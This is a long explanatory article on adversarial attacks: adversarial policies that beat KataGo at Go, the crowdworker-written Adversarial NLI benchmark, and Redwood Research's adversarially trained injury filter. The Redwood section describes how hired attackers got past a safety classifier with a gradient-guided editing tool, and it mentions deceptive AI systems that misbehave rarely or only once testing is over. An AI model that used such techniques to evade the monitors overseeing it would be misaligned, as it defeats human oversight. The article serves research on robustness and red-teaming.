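In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 × 19 points, and whoever controls more of the board wins. An attacker may play any legal move, so the attack is unrestricted. Checking whether the attack succeeded takes no extra work, because the rules determine who won.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by playing millions of games against itself. One might expect this to expose its weaknesses, because in idealised versions of such training, a program provably learns a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

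### Training against a frozen copy

For any position, KataGo's neural network gives a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of who will win. A search procedure then uses the network to look ahead along promising sequences of moves. "Visits" measure how many positions the search examines, and more visits make KataGo stronger but slower. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is superhuman above about 128 visits per move.

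The attacking program could run KataGo's network on any position and read the outputs, but had no access to its parameters. "Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs" calls this grey-box access. An ordinary opponent would see only the moves KataGo played. KataGo stayed fixed, so it could not learn from its losses.

The attacker started with random parameters and trained on its own moves in games against this frozen copy. The training rewarded winning, regardless of the margin. Because a random player always loses to KataGo, the attacker first faced early, weak versions, then later ones, and finally the latest version with more and more search.

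A Go program normally looks ahead by assuming that its opponent would choose moves as it does. Wang and colleagues changed this. At KataGo's turns, their search drew moves from the probabilities given by KataGo's own network. At the attacker's turns, it followed the move c with the highest value of

V(c) + α · P(c) · √(N − 1) / (1 + n(c))

- V(c) is the average estimated result of the positions examined after move c.
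- P(c) is the probability that the attacker's network gives to c.
- N counts the positions examined from the current one, and n(c) counts those that follow c.
- α sets how much the search favours moves it has examined less.

This models KataGo perfectly only when KataGo plays without search. Fully simulating its search would have multiplied the attacker's computation by KataGo's number of visits.

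### Win rates and cost

The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early. Two passes in a row end the game, and the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go, which count some stones that human players would agree to remove. Whether these wins were valid depended on which rules applied, and some people suspected that KataGo was passing as a person would, in a game it had really won. Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo was trained on the computer rules and configured to use them.

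A hard-coded ban on early passing stopped this attack completely. The researchers then trained a new attacker against the patched program, and it found a much more serious weakness. It also beat KataGo without the patch:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

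The attacker used only 600 search visits per move. More search helped KataGo, but ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. In five positions from games it had lost, KataGo still chose a losing move after a billion visits.

Training the attacker took as much compute as one V100, a data-centre processor, provides in 2,223 days, or about six years. Wang and colleagues put this at 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) revised the share to 10% in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* because they estimated that KataGo's training had used more compute.

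### The ring

In Go, a connected group of stones stays on the board as long as it touches at least one empty point. The opponent captures the group by filling the last such point.

The attacker places a small group that looks lost. KataGo surrounds it, and KataGo's stones form a closed ring. The attacker then gradually surrounds the ring. For much of this time KataGo could save the ring with a simple move, such as capturing the group inside, but it plays elsewhere. It typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% until shortly before the attacker captures the ring, often just one move before. Wang and colleagues think someone who had played for only a few months might find the saving move.

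David Wu, KataGo's developer, has suggested that the network may judge a group's safety by passing information from stone to stone, without detecting when that information has gone all the way around a ring. It would then count the same empty points several times and rate the ring as very safe. Tseng and colleagues tested the ring's effect with a position that Black was winning. Their own Go program estimated White's chance of winning at 79.9%, but the estimate fell to 1.7% when they changed one stone to break the ring. Rings are rare in normal games, so self-play gives a program little practice with them.

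### People and other programs

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, learned the method from the attacker's game records and then used it without a computer's help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo bot then available on a public server, and even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would beat almost anyone. Other people have since used the method against KataGo and four other strong programs: ELF OpenGo, FineArt, Leela Zero and Sai.

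The attacking program transferred less well to other Go programs, winning 6.1% of 132 games against Leela Zero and 3.5% of 142 against ELF OpenGo without further training. Its search still predicted KataGo's moves, so it often failed to anticipate the other programs' replies. A person who understood the strategy could adapt to them. The program's few wins are still notable because even the best human players almost never beat these programs by normal means.

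The attacker is a poor Go player, even though it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. A novice on the research team beat the attacker, and in more than 2,300 games on a public server it ranked at about the level of a beginner.

Elo ratings give each player one number and predict results from the difference between two players' numbers, so they cannot represent a circle like this. Wang and colleagues estimated that KataGo with 512 visits was over 600 points above the best human, which implies that the human would win at most about 3% of games and a beginner almost none. The attacker's wins show that a rating based on normal opponents is a poor guide to the worst case, not that KataGo is weaker than its rating suggests in normal play.

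### Three defences

From December 2022, Wu started 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from hand-picked positions with rings of stones. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 400 games against a new version of KataGo that used search. Wang and colleagues trained the attacker for another 1,155 V100-days, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

Tseng and colleagues tested three defences:

- **Hand-picked positions.** They attacked later versions of KataGo that had trained for longer on Wu's growing collection.
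- **Repeated attack and defence.** Over nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained a new attacker against the result. This is close to the adversarial training used for image classifiers.
- **A different network design.** KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods and might therefore misjudge large rings. The researchers trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

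All three failed against new attackers. The last column includes the cost of any earlier attacker from which training started.

| Defence | New attack | Win rate (defender's visits per move) | Attacker's training compute, relative to defender's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked positions, December 2023 | "Gift" | 91% (512) | 6% |
| Hand-picked positions, December 2023 | Ring | 65% (4,096), 27% (65,536) | 13% |
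| Hand-picked positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 75% (4,096), 56% (65,536) | 9% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, continued from the nine rounds | 59% (4,096), 42% (65,536) | 26% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, trained separately | 81% (512), 4% (4,096) | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 78% (65,536) | 467% |

Only the "gift" attack did not use a ring. KataGo gave away two stones and needed to capture one back, but the rule against repeating an earlier position made that illegal. KataGo's network receives the list of moves this rule forbids, so it had the information to avoid the mistake.

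Wu added positions from the two attacks on KataGo's December 2023 version to the program's training. Against the May 2024 version, the gift attack's win rate fell from 91% to 0%, and the ring attack's fell from 65% to 3%. The researchers then adapted an older attacker with 293 more V100-days of training, less than 1% of the compute used to train that version of KataGo. Its larger rings were no harder for people to handle than the old ones.

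The nine rounds made KataGo harder to beat, especially when it used more search, but slightly weakened its normal play. Finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to resist them. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest that this defence might work if varied attacks could be generated with less computation.

The vision transformer's figure is high partly because the program received little training. It played at about the level of a top professional, but its training used only 563 V100-days of compute, and adapting the original attacker to beat it took 409. As it grew stronger during training, it also became more vulnerable to ring attacks. Its failure shows that convolutional networks are not the sole cause of the vulnerability. The researchers suspect self-play, because a program playing copies of itself may never encounter the positions that expose a mistake they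 share.

Tseng and colleagues also proposed a standard called human robustness. A program fails it if a person of ordinary skill, without knowing what happens next, could take over at some point and consistently do much better. Every defended program failed, because an amateur can easily avoid these losses.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

The newest version of KataGo in those experiments dates from May 2024. More recent matches show that it remains strong in normal play. In July 2026, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, lost his first game to KataGo despite a two-stone head start. He won the second by 4.5 points, also with two stones, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* reports that he went on to win the series. KataGo had 20 seconds per move. Pelrine, by contrast, beat an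 older KataGo bot after giving it a nine-stone head start.

In August 2026, the former world champion Ke Jie said that people could now beat the best Go programs by "playing dumb", even after giving them a nine-stone head start. His remarks, reported in 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), suggest that the weakness persists, but they are not a test of any particular version.

Other researchers have looked for similar failures elsewhere. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which searches for situations that an agent handles badly and avoids the computation needed to train an opponent. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) reports that agents trained by self-play, mostly on small poker games, did badly when an attacker removed some of their moves. In one family of poker games, removing chosen moves did 2.2 times as much damage as removing random ones in a game with 50 states,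 and 4.8 times as much in a game with 5,531. This threat model differs from the one in Go, where an opponent cannot remove KataGo's legal moves.

### Does this apply to other systems?

The Go results are strong evidence that a system can perform very well on average and still have a systematic failure that is easy to exploit. The attackers won hundreds of games under fixed rules, people reproduced their method without a computer's help, and several independently built programs shared the weakness.

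Tseng and colleagues argue that robustness should be unusually easy to achieve in Go because the program is far better than any human, the attacker has few possible moves each turn, and training already consists of playing against an opponent. If robustness is this hard in Go, they expect it to be harder in more open-ended settings.

But Go also helps the attacker in ways that many applications do not. The attacker controls half the moves in a game that can last hundreds of turns, and can practise without limit against a fixed copy of the program. The owner of a commercial system could limit queries, ban suspicious users or update the model during an attack. These measures would not protect a program that anyone can download, and they might not stop an attack developed on a similar public program.

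*Beyond the Board*, a summary of the defence experiments, also mentions possible causes specific to Go's strategic dynamics or to self-play. Most image classifiers do not learn by self-play, so they may not share this weakness, though they have others. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. They suggest testing other training methods, including ones that use a varied population of opponents and ones that have produced strong poker and Stratego programs.

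KataGo might still be fixable even though these defences failed. Each defence increased the compute needed for at least some attacks, and Wang and colleagues thought that much more adversarial training might make the compute needed to exploit KataGo prohibitive. From a rough reading of their training curve, they estimated that training an attacker to win 90% of its games against the May 2023 version at 4,096 visits would take about 10,000 V100-days, more than four times the compute used for the original attacker.

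## Adversarial NLI, a dataset written by crowdworkers to fool models

Much of the work on Adversarial NLI, a dataset that crowdworkers wrote in 2019, went into judging whether the model or the attacker was wrong. Other people have to make that judgment when the attack is a sentence, whereas in Go the rules determine whether an attack has worked.

In natural language inference (NLI), a model reads a passage and a sentence called the hypothesis, then decides whether the passage makes the hypothesis definitely true (entailment), definitely false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). One passage in the dataset describes Kota Ramakrishna Karanth, an Indian lawyer and politician, as the elder brother of a noted novelist. The hypothesis is that he had a brother who was a novelist and a politician. The model answered "entailment", but the right answer is neutral, because the passage doesn't say whether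 the brother went into politics.

By 2019, the best models scored above 90% on SNLI and MultiNLI, two large NLI datasets that crowdworkers wrote without trying to fool a model. Part of that success came from models learning the workers' writing habits instead of the task. For example, workers tended to use "not" or "never" when they needed a contradiction. One model scored 71% on SNLI without seeing the passages.

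### How the loop worked

Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, put a model in front of the workers while they wrote. Each round had five steps:

1. A worker on Amazon's Mechanical Turk saw a passage and a target label, such as "definitely incorrect", and wrote a hypothesis to fit it.
2. The model gave its answer, and the worker saw the probability it assigned to each label.
3. If the model was right, the worker tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones. If it was wrong, the worker explained why it might have failed.
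4. Two other workers labelled each sentence that had fooled the model. If both agreed with the writer, the example counted as a confirmed error. If only one did, a third worker broke the tie.
5. The researchers trained a new model on the collected examples together with older data, and the next round began against that model.

The test sets contain only examples that the model got wrong and verifiers confirmed. The training sets also include examples that the model got right, and ones where the verifiers agreed on a different label from the writer's. Some workers wrote only for the test sets, so that a model could not score well on their examples by learning their writing style in training.

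### Three rounds

In the first round, workers tried to fool BERT, a language model from Google. The later rounds used RoBERTa, a stronger model of the same type. Nie and colleagues trained several copies of RoBERTa and picked one at random for each turn, so that workers would not just exploit the oddities of a single copy.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | BERT | RoBERTa, also trained on round 1 | RoBERTa, also trained on rounds 1 and 2 |
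| Source of passages | Wikipedia | Wikipedia | Wikipedia, news, fiction, speech, how-to guides |
| Training examples | 16,946 | 45,460 | 100,459 |
| Test examples | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Apparent model errors | 29.7% | 16.6% | 17.5% |
| Confirmed model errors | 18.3% | 8.1% | 8.6% |
| Average tries per passage | 3.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Median time per confirmed error | 125 seconds | 189 seconds | 157 seconds |

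The model also became harder to fool in the third round, although the overall figures don't show this because the round used more varied passages, which made it easier for the attackers. On Wikipedia passages alone, the confirmed error rate fell to 6.9% and the average number of tries rose to 7.4.

Verifiers confirmed 62% of the model's apparent errors in the first round but only 49% in the second and third. A drop is expected as a model improves, because the model makes fewer mistakes while the writers keep making theirs, so writer mistakes account for a larger share of the disagreements. Without verification, the model's error rate in the later rounds would have appeared about twice as high as it was.

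Nie and colleagues raised crowdworkers' pay as the rounds got harder and added a bonus for each confirmed model error, but did not publish the rates. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) reports that the average example cost about $1.00 to write and check, compared with about $0.50 for SNLI and $0.64 for MultiNLI.

Retraining helped only a little. The next table gives accuracy on each round's test set, where guessing would score 33%. The first row is for BERT and the others are for RoBERTa.

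| Test set | Target model | After adding that round's training data | After training on all three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 0% | 44.2% | 57.4% |
| Round 2 | 19.3% | 44.3% | 48.9% |
| Round 3 | 20.4% | 44.4% | 44.4% |

The first-round test set was built only from examples that BERT got wrong, so BERT scored zero on it. The RoBERTa copies scored above zero because each example had to fool only the copy its writer was working against. These models still scored worse than guessing, so the workers had found weaknesses that the copies shared.

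Even the retrained RoBERTa gained little from reading the passages in the later rounds. A version that saw only the hypotheses scored 46.3% on round 2 and 42.8% on round 3, within three points of the full model. Nie and colleagues took this as a sign that the test sets were hard, since a RoBERTa trained only on Adversarial NLI had learned ordinary NLI well enough to score about 86% on MultiNLI.

### What the workers wrote

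An expert annotator sorted 500 examples from each round by the kind of inference they needed. On average, 58% required outside knowledge or reasoning about facts, such as knowing that lampposts don't move. Numbers and dates were common in the first two rounds, probably because Wikipedia articles tend to open with them, but less common in the third.

The annotator flagged only 3% to 4% of examples as ambiguous or debatable, but some of the others are debatable too. In one, a man gives all the information he feels comfortable sharing, and the hypothesis is that he gave some of it. The dataset labels this a contradiction, because "some" usually suggests "not all". RoBERTa answered "entailment", which is correct in logic, where "some" doesn't rule out "all". Another passage describes a 2004 remake of a 1978 horror film with the same title, and the hypothesis gives the film's age as both 41 and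 15 years. Both ages were correct in 2019, when the worker wrote the hypothesis, but are now out of date.

Even among the examples kept for testing, individual verifiers chose the writer's label only about 85% of the time. The rate is similar for SNLI and MultiNLI, so the adversarial setting did not produce unusually poor labels. But with this much disagreement, a score near 100% would be hard to interpret.

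### Before and after Adversarial NLI

Researchers had set people against models before. In a 2017 contest called Build It Break It, some teams trained language systems and others wrote examples to break them. In 2019, trivia enthusiasts wrote quiz questions to defeat question-answering models, and another group ran several rounds of attacks on an offensive-language detector. *Beat the AI* (2020) applied the method to reading comprehension, with three progressively stronger models as targets.

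Facebook's AI researchers then built Dynabench, a website where anyone could try to fool current models and other people would check the results. It opened in September 2020 with four tasks: NLI, question answering, sentiment analysis and hate speech detection. Meta AI's *Introducing Dynabench* (2020) argued that models should be judged by their error rate when people interact with them, not by their score on a fixed test. It also claimed that, with the new method, "the process cannot saturate". A benchmark saturates when the best models all score too high to be told apart. GLUE, a popular collection of language tests, had saturated within about a year.

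The tasks used different kinds of attackers. For sentiment analysis, workers did better when they edited a sentence from a real review than when they started from scratch, because the edited sentences were more varied. For hate speech, the organisers hired and trained analysts because the judgments were too difficult for casual workers. *Dynatask* (2022) later let outside researchers set up their own tasks.

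### A randomised test of the training data

Examples that fool a model make a hard test, but they may not make good training material. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) tested this in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* by randomly assigning workers to one of three groups. One group tried to fool BERT, another tried to fool ELECTRA, a slightly stronger model, and the third wrote questions with no model present. All three groups used the same 10,000 short Wikipedia passages. Workers wrote five questions about each passage they saw and marked the answers in the text.

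The base pay was $0.75 for five questions. Workers in the first two groups earned another $0.15 for each question the model got wrong, so they could double their pay. The whole study involved 984 workers, took seven months and cost about $50,000.

Kaushik and colleagues then trained models on equal numbers of questions from each source and compared them on two kinds of test. On adversarial questions from *Beat the AI*, the models trained on adversarial data usually did better. A RoBERTa model trained on questions that had fooled BERT gave the exact answer 6 to 10 percentage points more often than one trained on ordinary questions.

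But on nine of 12 other question-answering datasets, BERT did significantly better after training on ordinary questions than after training on questions that had fooled it, and on six the gap was more than ten points. On questions about biomedical research, for example, it gave the exact answer 35.1% of the time after ordinary training and 23.5% after training on questions that had fooled it. The clearest exception was DROP, another adversarially collected dataset.

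The workers' choice of questions may explain part of this. BERT was good at finding dates and names, and workers who noticed had a financial reason to ask about something else. Of 1,130 ordinary test questions, 148 began with "when", compared with 50 of 1,130 questions that fooled BERT. Training on the questions that fooled BERT therefore gives a model far fewer examples of a very common kind of question.

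Training only on the successful attacks was usually worse than training on a random sample of everything the same workers had written. So any benefit came more from the workers' attempts to write hard questions than from whether the model failed. Mistakes in the workers' answers may also partly explain the worse results. Other workers checked only about 20% of the questions, and if the pattern from Adversarial NLI holds here, the questions that appeared to fool the model were the most likely to contain such mistakes.

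### Twenty rounds instead of one

Kaushik and colleagues collected a single round of data against fixed models. Wallace and colleagues suspected that one round was too few, and their study, *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, ran for 20. To make that feasible, they used only ten passages and reduced the task to two labels, entailed or not. One group of workers wrote without a model, a second tried to fool the same model throughout, and a third tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round. Each group wrote 11,000 hypotheses, of which about 7,000 remained after checks by at least three other people.

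The test had about 980 hypotheses on the same ten passages. Researchers had written the hypotheses to be difficult, but without a model to fool. Individual people labelled 93.2% of them correctly.

For the first four rounds, the model trained on ordinary data was the most accurate. It then lost its lead because further ordinary examples added little, while the adversarial ones kept helping. After 20 rounds, the model trained on data from the third group reached 84.4% accuracy and made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary data. The model trained on data from the fixed-model group scored between the two.

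The hypotheses from the third group were longer, more varied and more complex than the ordinary ones, and a model that never saw the passage had more trouble guessing their labels. Each example cost about twice as much as an ordinary one, but Wallace and colleagues still considered them better value because a few helped more than many ordinary ones. The benefit was smaller for a newer model, ALBERT, which scored 85.8% with data from the third group and 83.1% with ordinary data.

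### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies conflict less than their main conclusions suggest, because ordinary data did better in both in the short run. Kaushik and colleagues stopped after one round, and Wallace and colleagues would have reached a similar conclusion if they had stopped after four.

The tests also differed. Wallace and colleagues trained their model on about 700 examples for each of ten passages, then measured its accuracy on new sentences about the same passages. Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT on about three questions per passage and tested it on material from entirely different sources. When Wallace and colleagues tested their models on two outside NLI datasets, the adversarial data gave no advantage either, and all three models did about as well as the one they had started from. Twenty rounds therefore made a model better at the material the workers had covered,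 but these experiments don't show that the model became better at language in general.

The effect of adversarial training data also depends on what else the model has trained on. The models in the 20-round study had already trained on large ordinary NLI datasets. Many of the models in the question-answering study trained only on the new questions, and when Kaushik and colleagues added the original training data, the adversarial questions did less harm. When Nie and colleagues replaced part of their ordinary training data with the same amount of adversarial data, RoBERTa's accuracy on round 1 development examples rose from 45.1% to 72.6%, while its accuracy on SNLI and MultiNLI changed by half a point or less. Kiela and colleagues recommend mixing ordinary and adversarial data.

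### Different without being better

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, accepted that ordinary benchmarks had become too easy but thought adversarial ones were the wrong remedy, for two main reasons.

One problem is that a test built from one model's errors favours models that make different errors, as with ImageNet-A. Bowman and Dahl warned that this gives developers a reason to build models that are "different without being better", for example by avoiding the target model's training data.

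The scores on Adversarial NLI show some sign that a dataset written to fool one model puts that model at a disadvantage. After training on all the data, RoBERTa beat XLNet on MultiNLI by more than a point. On round 3, where RoBERTa had been the target, XLNet scored higher, at 48.3% to RoBERTa's 44.4%. BERT trailed RoBERTa by about five points on MultiNLI but by less than one on round 3. Someone who saw only the round 3 scores would rank the three models wrongly, or at least miss how far apart they were.

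The other objection is that workers learn to avoid skills the target model already handles, so those skills drop out of the test. A later model could then lose one of them without anyone noticing. Skills can drop out quickly, as the missing "when" questions in the question-answering study show.

Kiela and colleagues conceded much of this in the Dynabench paper. They proposed collecting examples against several models with different designs, and testing new models on every past round and on good ordinary test sets, so that old skills are still tested. They called it "a very valid criticism" that nobody can collect the errors of future models in advance. They had no full answer to it, but hoped that a varied group of good models would be close enough. Their aim also differed from Bowman and Dahl's. A benchmark of average ability needs to cover the whole task, but someone who plans to use a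 model in a critical system may care more about the worst case.

*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) tested many models on Adversarial NLI and a similar dataset to determine whether such data makes for good evaluation. It found that stronger target models lead to harder examples, but with only two target models to compare, it reached no firm conclusion.

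Bowman and Dahl preferred larger ordinary test sets with more careful labels, but these are expensive to build. Telling a model with 98.1% accuracy from one with 98% takes about a hundred times as many examples as telling 81% from 80%. They estimated that 500,000 examples with ten labels each would cost more than $1 million. Adversarial collection avoids some of this expense because it leaves out the easy examples, on which good models barely differ.

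The two sides came closest to agreeing about contests. Bowman and Dahl did not object to a competition in which people attack several systems separately and the organisers compare how hard each one is to fool. Every model then faces attacks on its own weaknesses, so a model gains no advantage from being different from the others. The comparison would use something close to the error rate that Dynabench was designed to measure. Nie and colleagues pointed out, however, that error rates are comparable only if the attackers are equally skilled and the passages equally difficult.

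### A moving target that stopped

Nie and colleagues report that in 2020 GPT-3 scored 36.8%, 34.0% and 40.2% on the three rounds, barely better than guessing. *Lost in Inference* (2024) found that even the largest models it tested, including one with 405 billion parameters, did not exceed 70%, though they did substantially better on the other NLI datasets. Adversarial NLI therefore stayed difficult for years longer than GLUE, as its designers had hoped.

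Published scores for the leading models of 2026 are hard to find, and the 2024 figure is a poor guide to them. It is also unclear how much models can still improve. If individual verifiers matched the official label about 85% of the time, a model at 70% was already much closer to human performance than to guessing, and some of its remaining "errors" may be defensible readings. *Lost in Inference* found evidence of this on MultiNLI, where average accuracy rose by more than five points with corrected labels.

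The designers planned to respond to saturation by collecting another round. They started a fourth on Dynabench, but by April 2021 the platform's NLI total was only about 1,000 examples larger than the original three rounds. Researchers still use those rounds. *The ROI of Small Examples*, published in November 2026, uses round 3 as one of its test tasks, seven years after workers wrote it to fool a version of RoBERTa. The claim that the process cannot saturate assumed that someone would keep collecting new rounds. Without them, Adversarial NLI is an ordinary fixed benchmark that is also biased towards models unlike the ones it was written to fool.

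Each new round also takes more work than the last. Between the first and second rounds, the confirmed error rate fell by more than half and the median time per confirmed error rose by half. Those workers faced models far weaker than today's. Kiela and colleagues wrote in 2021 that models had already become harder to fool, and predicted that linguists skilled at probing models' decision boundaries would become essential.

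Language models could write and check adversarial examples more cheaply than crowdworkers. In *VAULT* (2025), one model writes the hypotheses, and an example is accepted only if a panel of three other models agrees on its label. The target was a small version of RoBERTa with 125 million parameters, much weaker than the models that wrote and checked the examples. If the target were a leading model, no stronger models would be available to check the labels, and a panel that made the same mistakes as the target would accept its wrong answers as correct and reject the examples that exposed them.

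## Hired attackers against a filter for violent text

The crowdworkers who wrote Adversarial NLI typically needed two or three minutes for each confirmed error. In 2021, Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety laboratory, set out to build a classifier that people could not fool at all, and it used the attackers' time per failure as one measure of progress. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes the experiment, which combined all three ways of finding adversarial inputs. Redwood hired people to search for failures and let them submit any text that described an injury. In the last stage, the attackers edited existing passages word by word with a computer's help, much as a perturbation attack changes pixels, but without a norm bound.

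### A stand-in for catastrophe

A language model that Redwood had trained on fan fiction was given three sentences of a story and generated a fourth. A smaller model, the classifier, then scored how likely the new sentence was to describe somebody being injured. If the score was above a threshold, the system discarded the sentence and the language model generated another, up to 100 times.

A sentence failed if its most natural reading was that a living person or animal was injured, or that an earlier injury was worse than the reader would have expected. An injury had to be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, and illness and death also counted. Damage to skeletons and robots did not count, so the people labelling the text had to ask about vampires and the Terminator, according to Shlegeris (2021), in *Redwood Research’s current project*.

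Redwood's real concern was AI systems powerful enough that a single bad action could be catastrophic. People might be able to recognise such an action, but having them examine every action would be too slow or expensive, so a cheaper classifier would have to do the checking almost perfectly. The choice of injuries was arbitrary, but it gave the researchers a task that non-experts could judge, a small model could do fairly well, and no simple program could check. In *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (Filan, 2022), Ziegler said that an automatic check might have tempted them to rely on unlimited free labels, which they did not expect to have in a real case.

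The researchers measured the filter's failures on ordinary story text and under attack. Ziegler loosely matched these two measurements to two ways a deceptive AI system might get through testing. It could misbehave at random, but so rarely that testers would probably miss it, or it could behave well until something unusual showed that testing was over.

### Three sources of attacks

Redwood trained its first classifier on 166,210 labelled snippets, each made up of three sentences and a continuation. People could easily fool it, so Redwood began collecting its failures to train on.

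Contractors first wrote snippets from scratch on a web page that showed the classifier's score. They could submit a snippet once its score fell below 5%, as long as they believed it still described an injury.

Writing adversarial examples by hand was slow, so Ziegler and colleagues had GPT-3 paraphrase existing ones. They kept only paraphrases that the classifier accepted, and people labelled each one again because the rewording often removed the injury. This saved time because people can check a sentence much faster than they can invent one. GPT-3 was far larger than the classifier, and the researchers acknowledge that using it could count as cheating, since nobody will have a stronger model to help attack the most powerful one.

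In the final stage, contractors edited existing violent snippets with a tool that highlighted the words most likely to affect the score. It identified these words using the gradient of the classifier's output with respect to each word's embedding. When a contractor clicked on a word, another language model proposed plausible replacements, and the tool ranked them by how far they would lower the score. The contractor had to choose changes that kept the injury in the text. In one recorded session, an attacker took 23 minutes to lower a score from 67% to 0.2%, though some manual edits raised it along the way.

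| Source | Snippets for training | Share labelled injurious | Approximate number of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written from scratch | 1,492 | 46% | 690 |
| Paraphrased by GPT-3 | 12,514 | 21% | 2,630 |
| Edited with the tool | 4,904 | 62% | 3,040 |

That makes about 6,400 failures for training. The researchers also trained on the snippets that turned out to be harmless.

### Setting the threshold

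A classifier that rejects everything never lets a description of injury through, so the researchers also measured how filtering affected the quality of the stories. They showed people pairs of continuations, one filtered and one unfiltered, and asked which was better. If filtering did no harm, people would prefer the filtered one 50% of the time. The researchers chose the strictest threshold at which they were confident that this figure stayed above 48%.

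The resulting thresholds were between 0.17% and 0.21%, far stricter than the 5% that contractors had to get under while producing training data. Some failures in the training data may therefore have differed from those that would get past the finished filter.

Filtering rejected more than half of the sentences the generator proposed, yet people still preferred the filtered sentence about 49% of the time. This was possible because a story can continue in many acceptable ways. Ziegler expected quality to fall more on tasks with fewer good answers.

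### Failures on ordinary text

To test the classifiers on ordinary text, Redwood collected 100,033 new snippets. Two people labelled each one, and a third settled disagreements. They found injuries in 2,447 snippets, or 2.4%. The baseline classifier, which had no adversarial training, and the final classifier, trained on all three kinds of attack, each missed two of these.

The failure rate of the whole system takes another step to estimate. In the middle of a fight scene, the generator may propose many violent sentences before the classifier accepts one, and each is another chance for the classifier to make a mistake. Ziegler and colleagues therefore gave more weight to snippets from such scenes:

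failure rate = Σ(w × c) / Σw, where w = 1/p

The sums cover the snippets that the classifier accepted. For each one, c is 1 if people found an injury and 0 if they did not, and p is the share of 100 alternative continuations of the same prompt that the classifier accepted. A snippet from a prompt where the classifier accepted five of the 100 counts 20 times as much as one from a prompt where it accepted all 100.

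By this estimate, filtering with the baseline classifier cut the rate of injuries from 2.4% to 0.003%, or about one sentence in 33,000. The final classifier's rate was 0.002%, but with so few failures the difference could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence intervals ran from zero to 0.007% for the baseline and from zero to 0.0056% for the final classifier, and the researchers warned that these were probably too narrow.

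Almost all of the improvement on ordinary text therefore came from normal training and a strict threshold. Adversarial training did no measurable harm, even though the researchers removed an ordinary example for every adversarial one they added, to keep the training sets the same size. Both of the final classifier's misses were debatable. One was a remark that a character had not looked well when last seen.

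### Time per failure

In the main adversarial test, each contractor attacked a randomly chosen classifier each day without knowing which one. Other contractors checked whether the submitted snippets really described injuries. The researchers then divided the total time spent attacking each classifier by the number of confirmed failures.

| | Baseline classifier | Final classifier |
|---|---|---|
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
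| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

Adversarial training roughly doubled the time attackers needed, with or without the tool. But at 26 minutes per failure, one person could still find about 18 in an eight-hour day. Shlegeris had hoped for a classifier good enough that nobody could find a prompt with a noticeable chance of producing an injury.

The tool sped up the attack by a factor of about 1.5 to 1.7. An earlier, informal trial had suggested a factor of ten, but it was smaller than the later comparison and is weaker evidence. In that trial, one contractor found a failure every 20 minutes with the tool and only one in 3.5 hours without it.

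The final classifier also resisted attacks written against the earlier versions. Attacks that fooled the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier versions, so most of its remaining weaknesses were old ones that adversarial training had failed to remove.

### Redwood's correction

Redwood first announced these results as progress towards techniques that might substantially reduce the risk from deceptive AI systems. It later acknowledged, in a notice added to the announcement, that the tone had been too positive, and published a less favourable account. Ziegler had already told Filan that the results were "a little bit disappointing".

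One reason was that serious failures remained. Most of the contractors' snippets described injuries indirectly, for example by implying that someone had died earlier. But Ziegler and colleagues report that one researcher, after about an hour with the tool, found a snippet that the classifier accepted even though a character unambiguously dies in it.

The classifier also seems to have learned little from the attacks. Redwood tested it on a separate set of tool-edited snippets, most of which described injuries. When Redwood raised the threshold to 50%, so that the classifier rejected only text it rated more likely injurious than not, it accepted more than 99% of them. Adversarial training had raised the scores of such snippets enough for the classifier to reject many of them at the stricter threshold, but it still rated them as probably harmless. Redwood suspected that much of the measured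 gain came from the classifier recognising the style of tool-edited text. If so, it may be no better at resisting attacks written in another way. Mądry and colleagues had seen a similar problem in image classifiers trained only on a one-step attack.

Redwood did not conclude that adversarial training cannot work, because its own choices might explain the weak results. It would have made several changes:

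- **A narrower definition of failure.** The labels included many ambiguous cases, so the classifier had to solve a harder problem than the researchers intended. Ziegler would have tested it only on clear injuries and trained it to reject a wider range of text, as a safety margin.
- **Rewards for severe failures.** The instructions told contractors to get the score as low as possible while keeping an injury, which encouraged borderline examples.
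- **More frequent retraining.** Redwood updated the classifier only once while collecting attacks with the tool, so contractors could keep using the same tactics.
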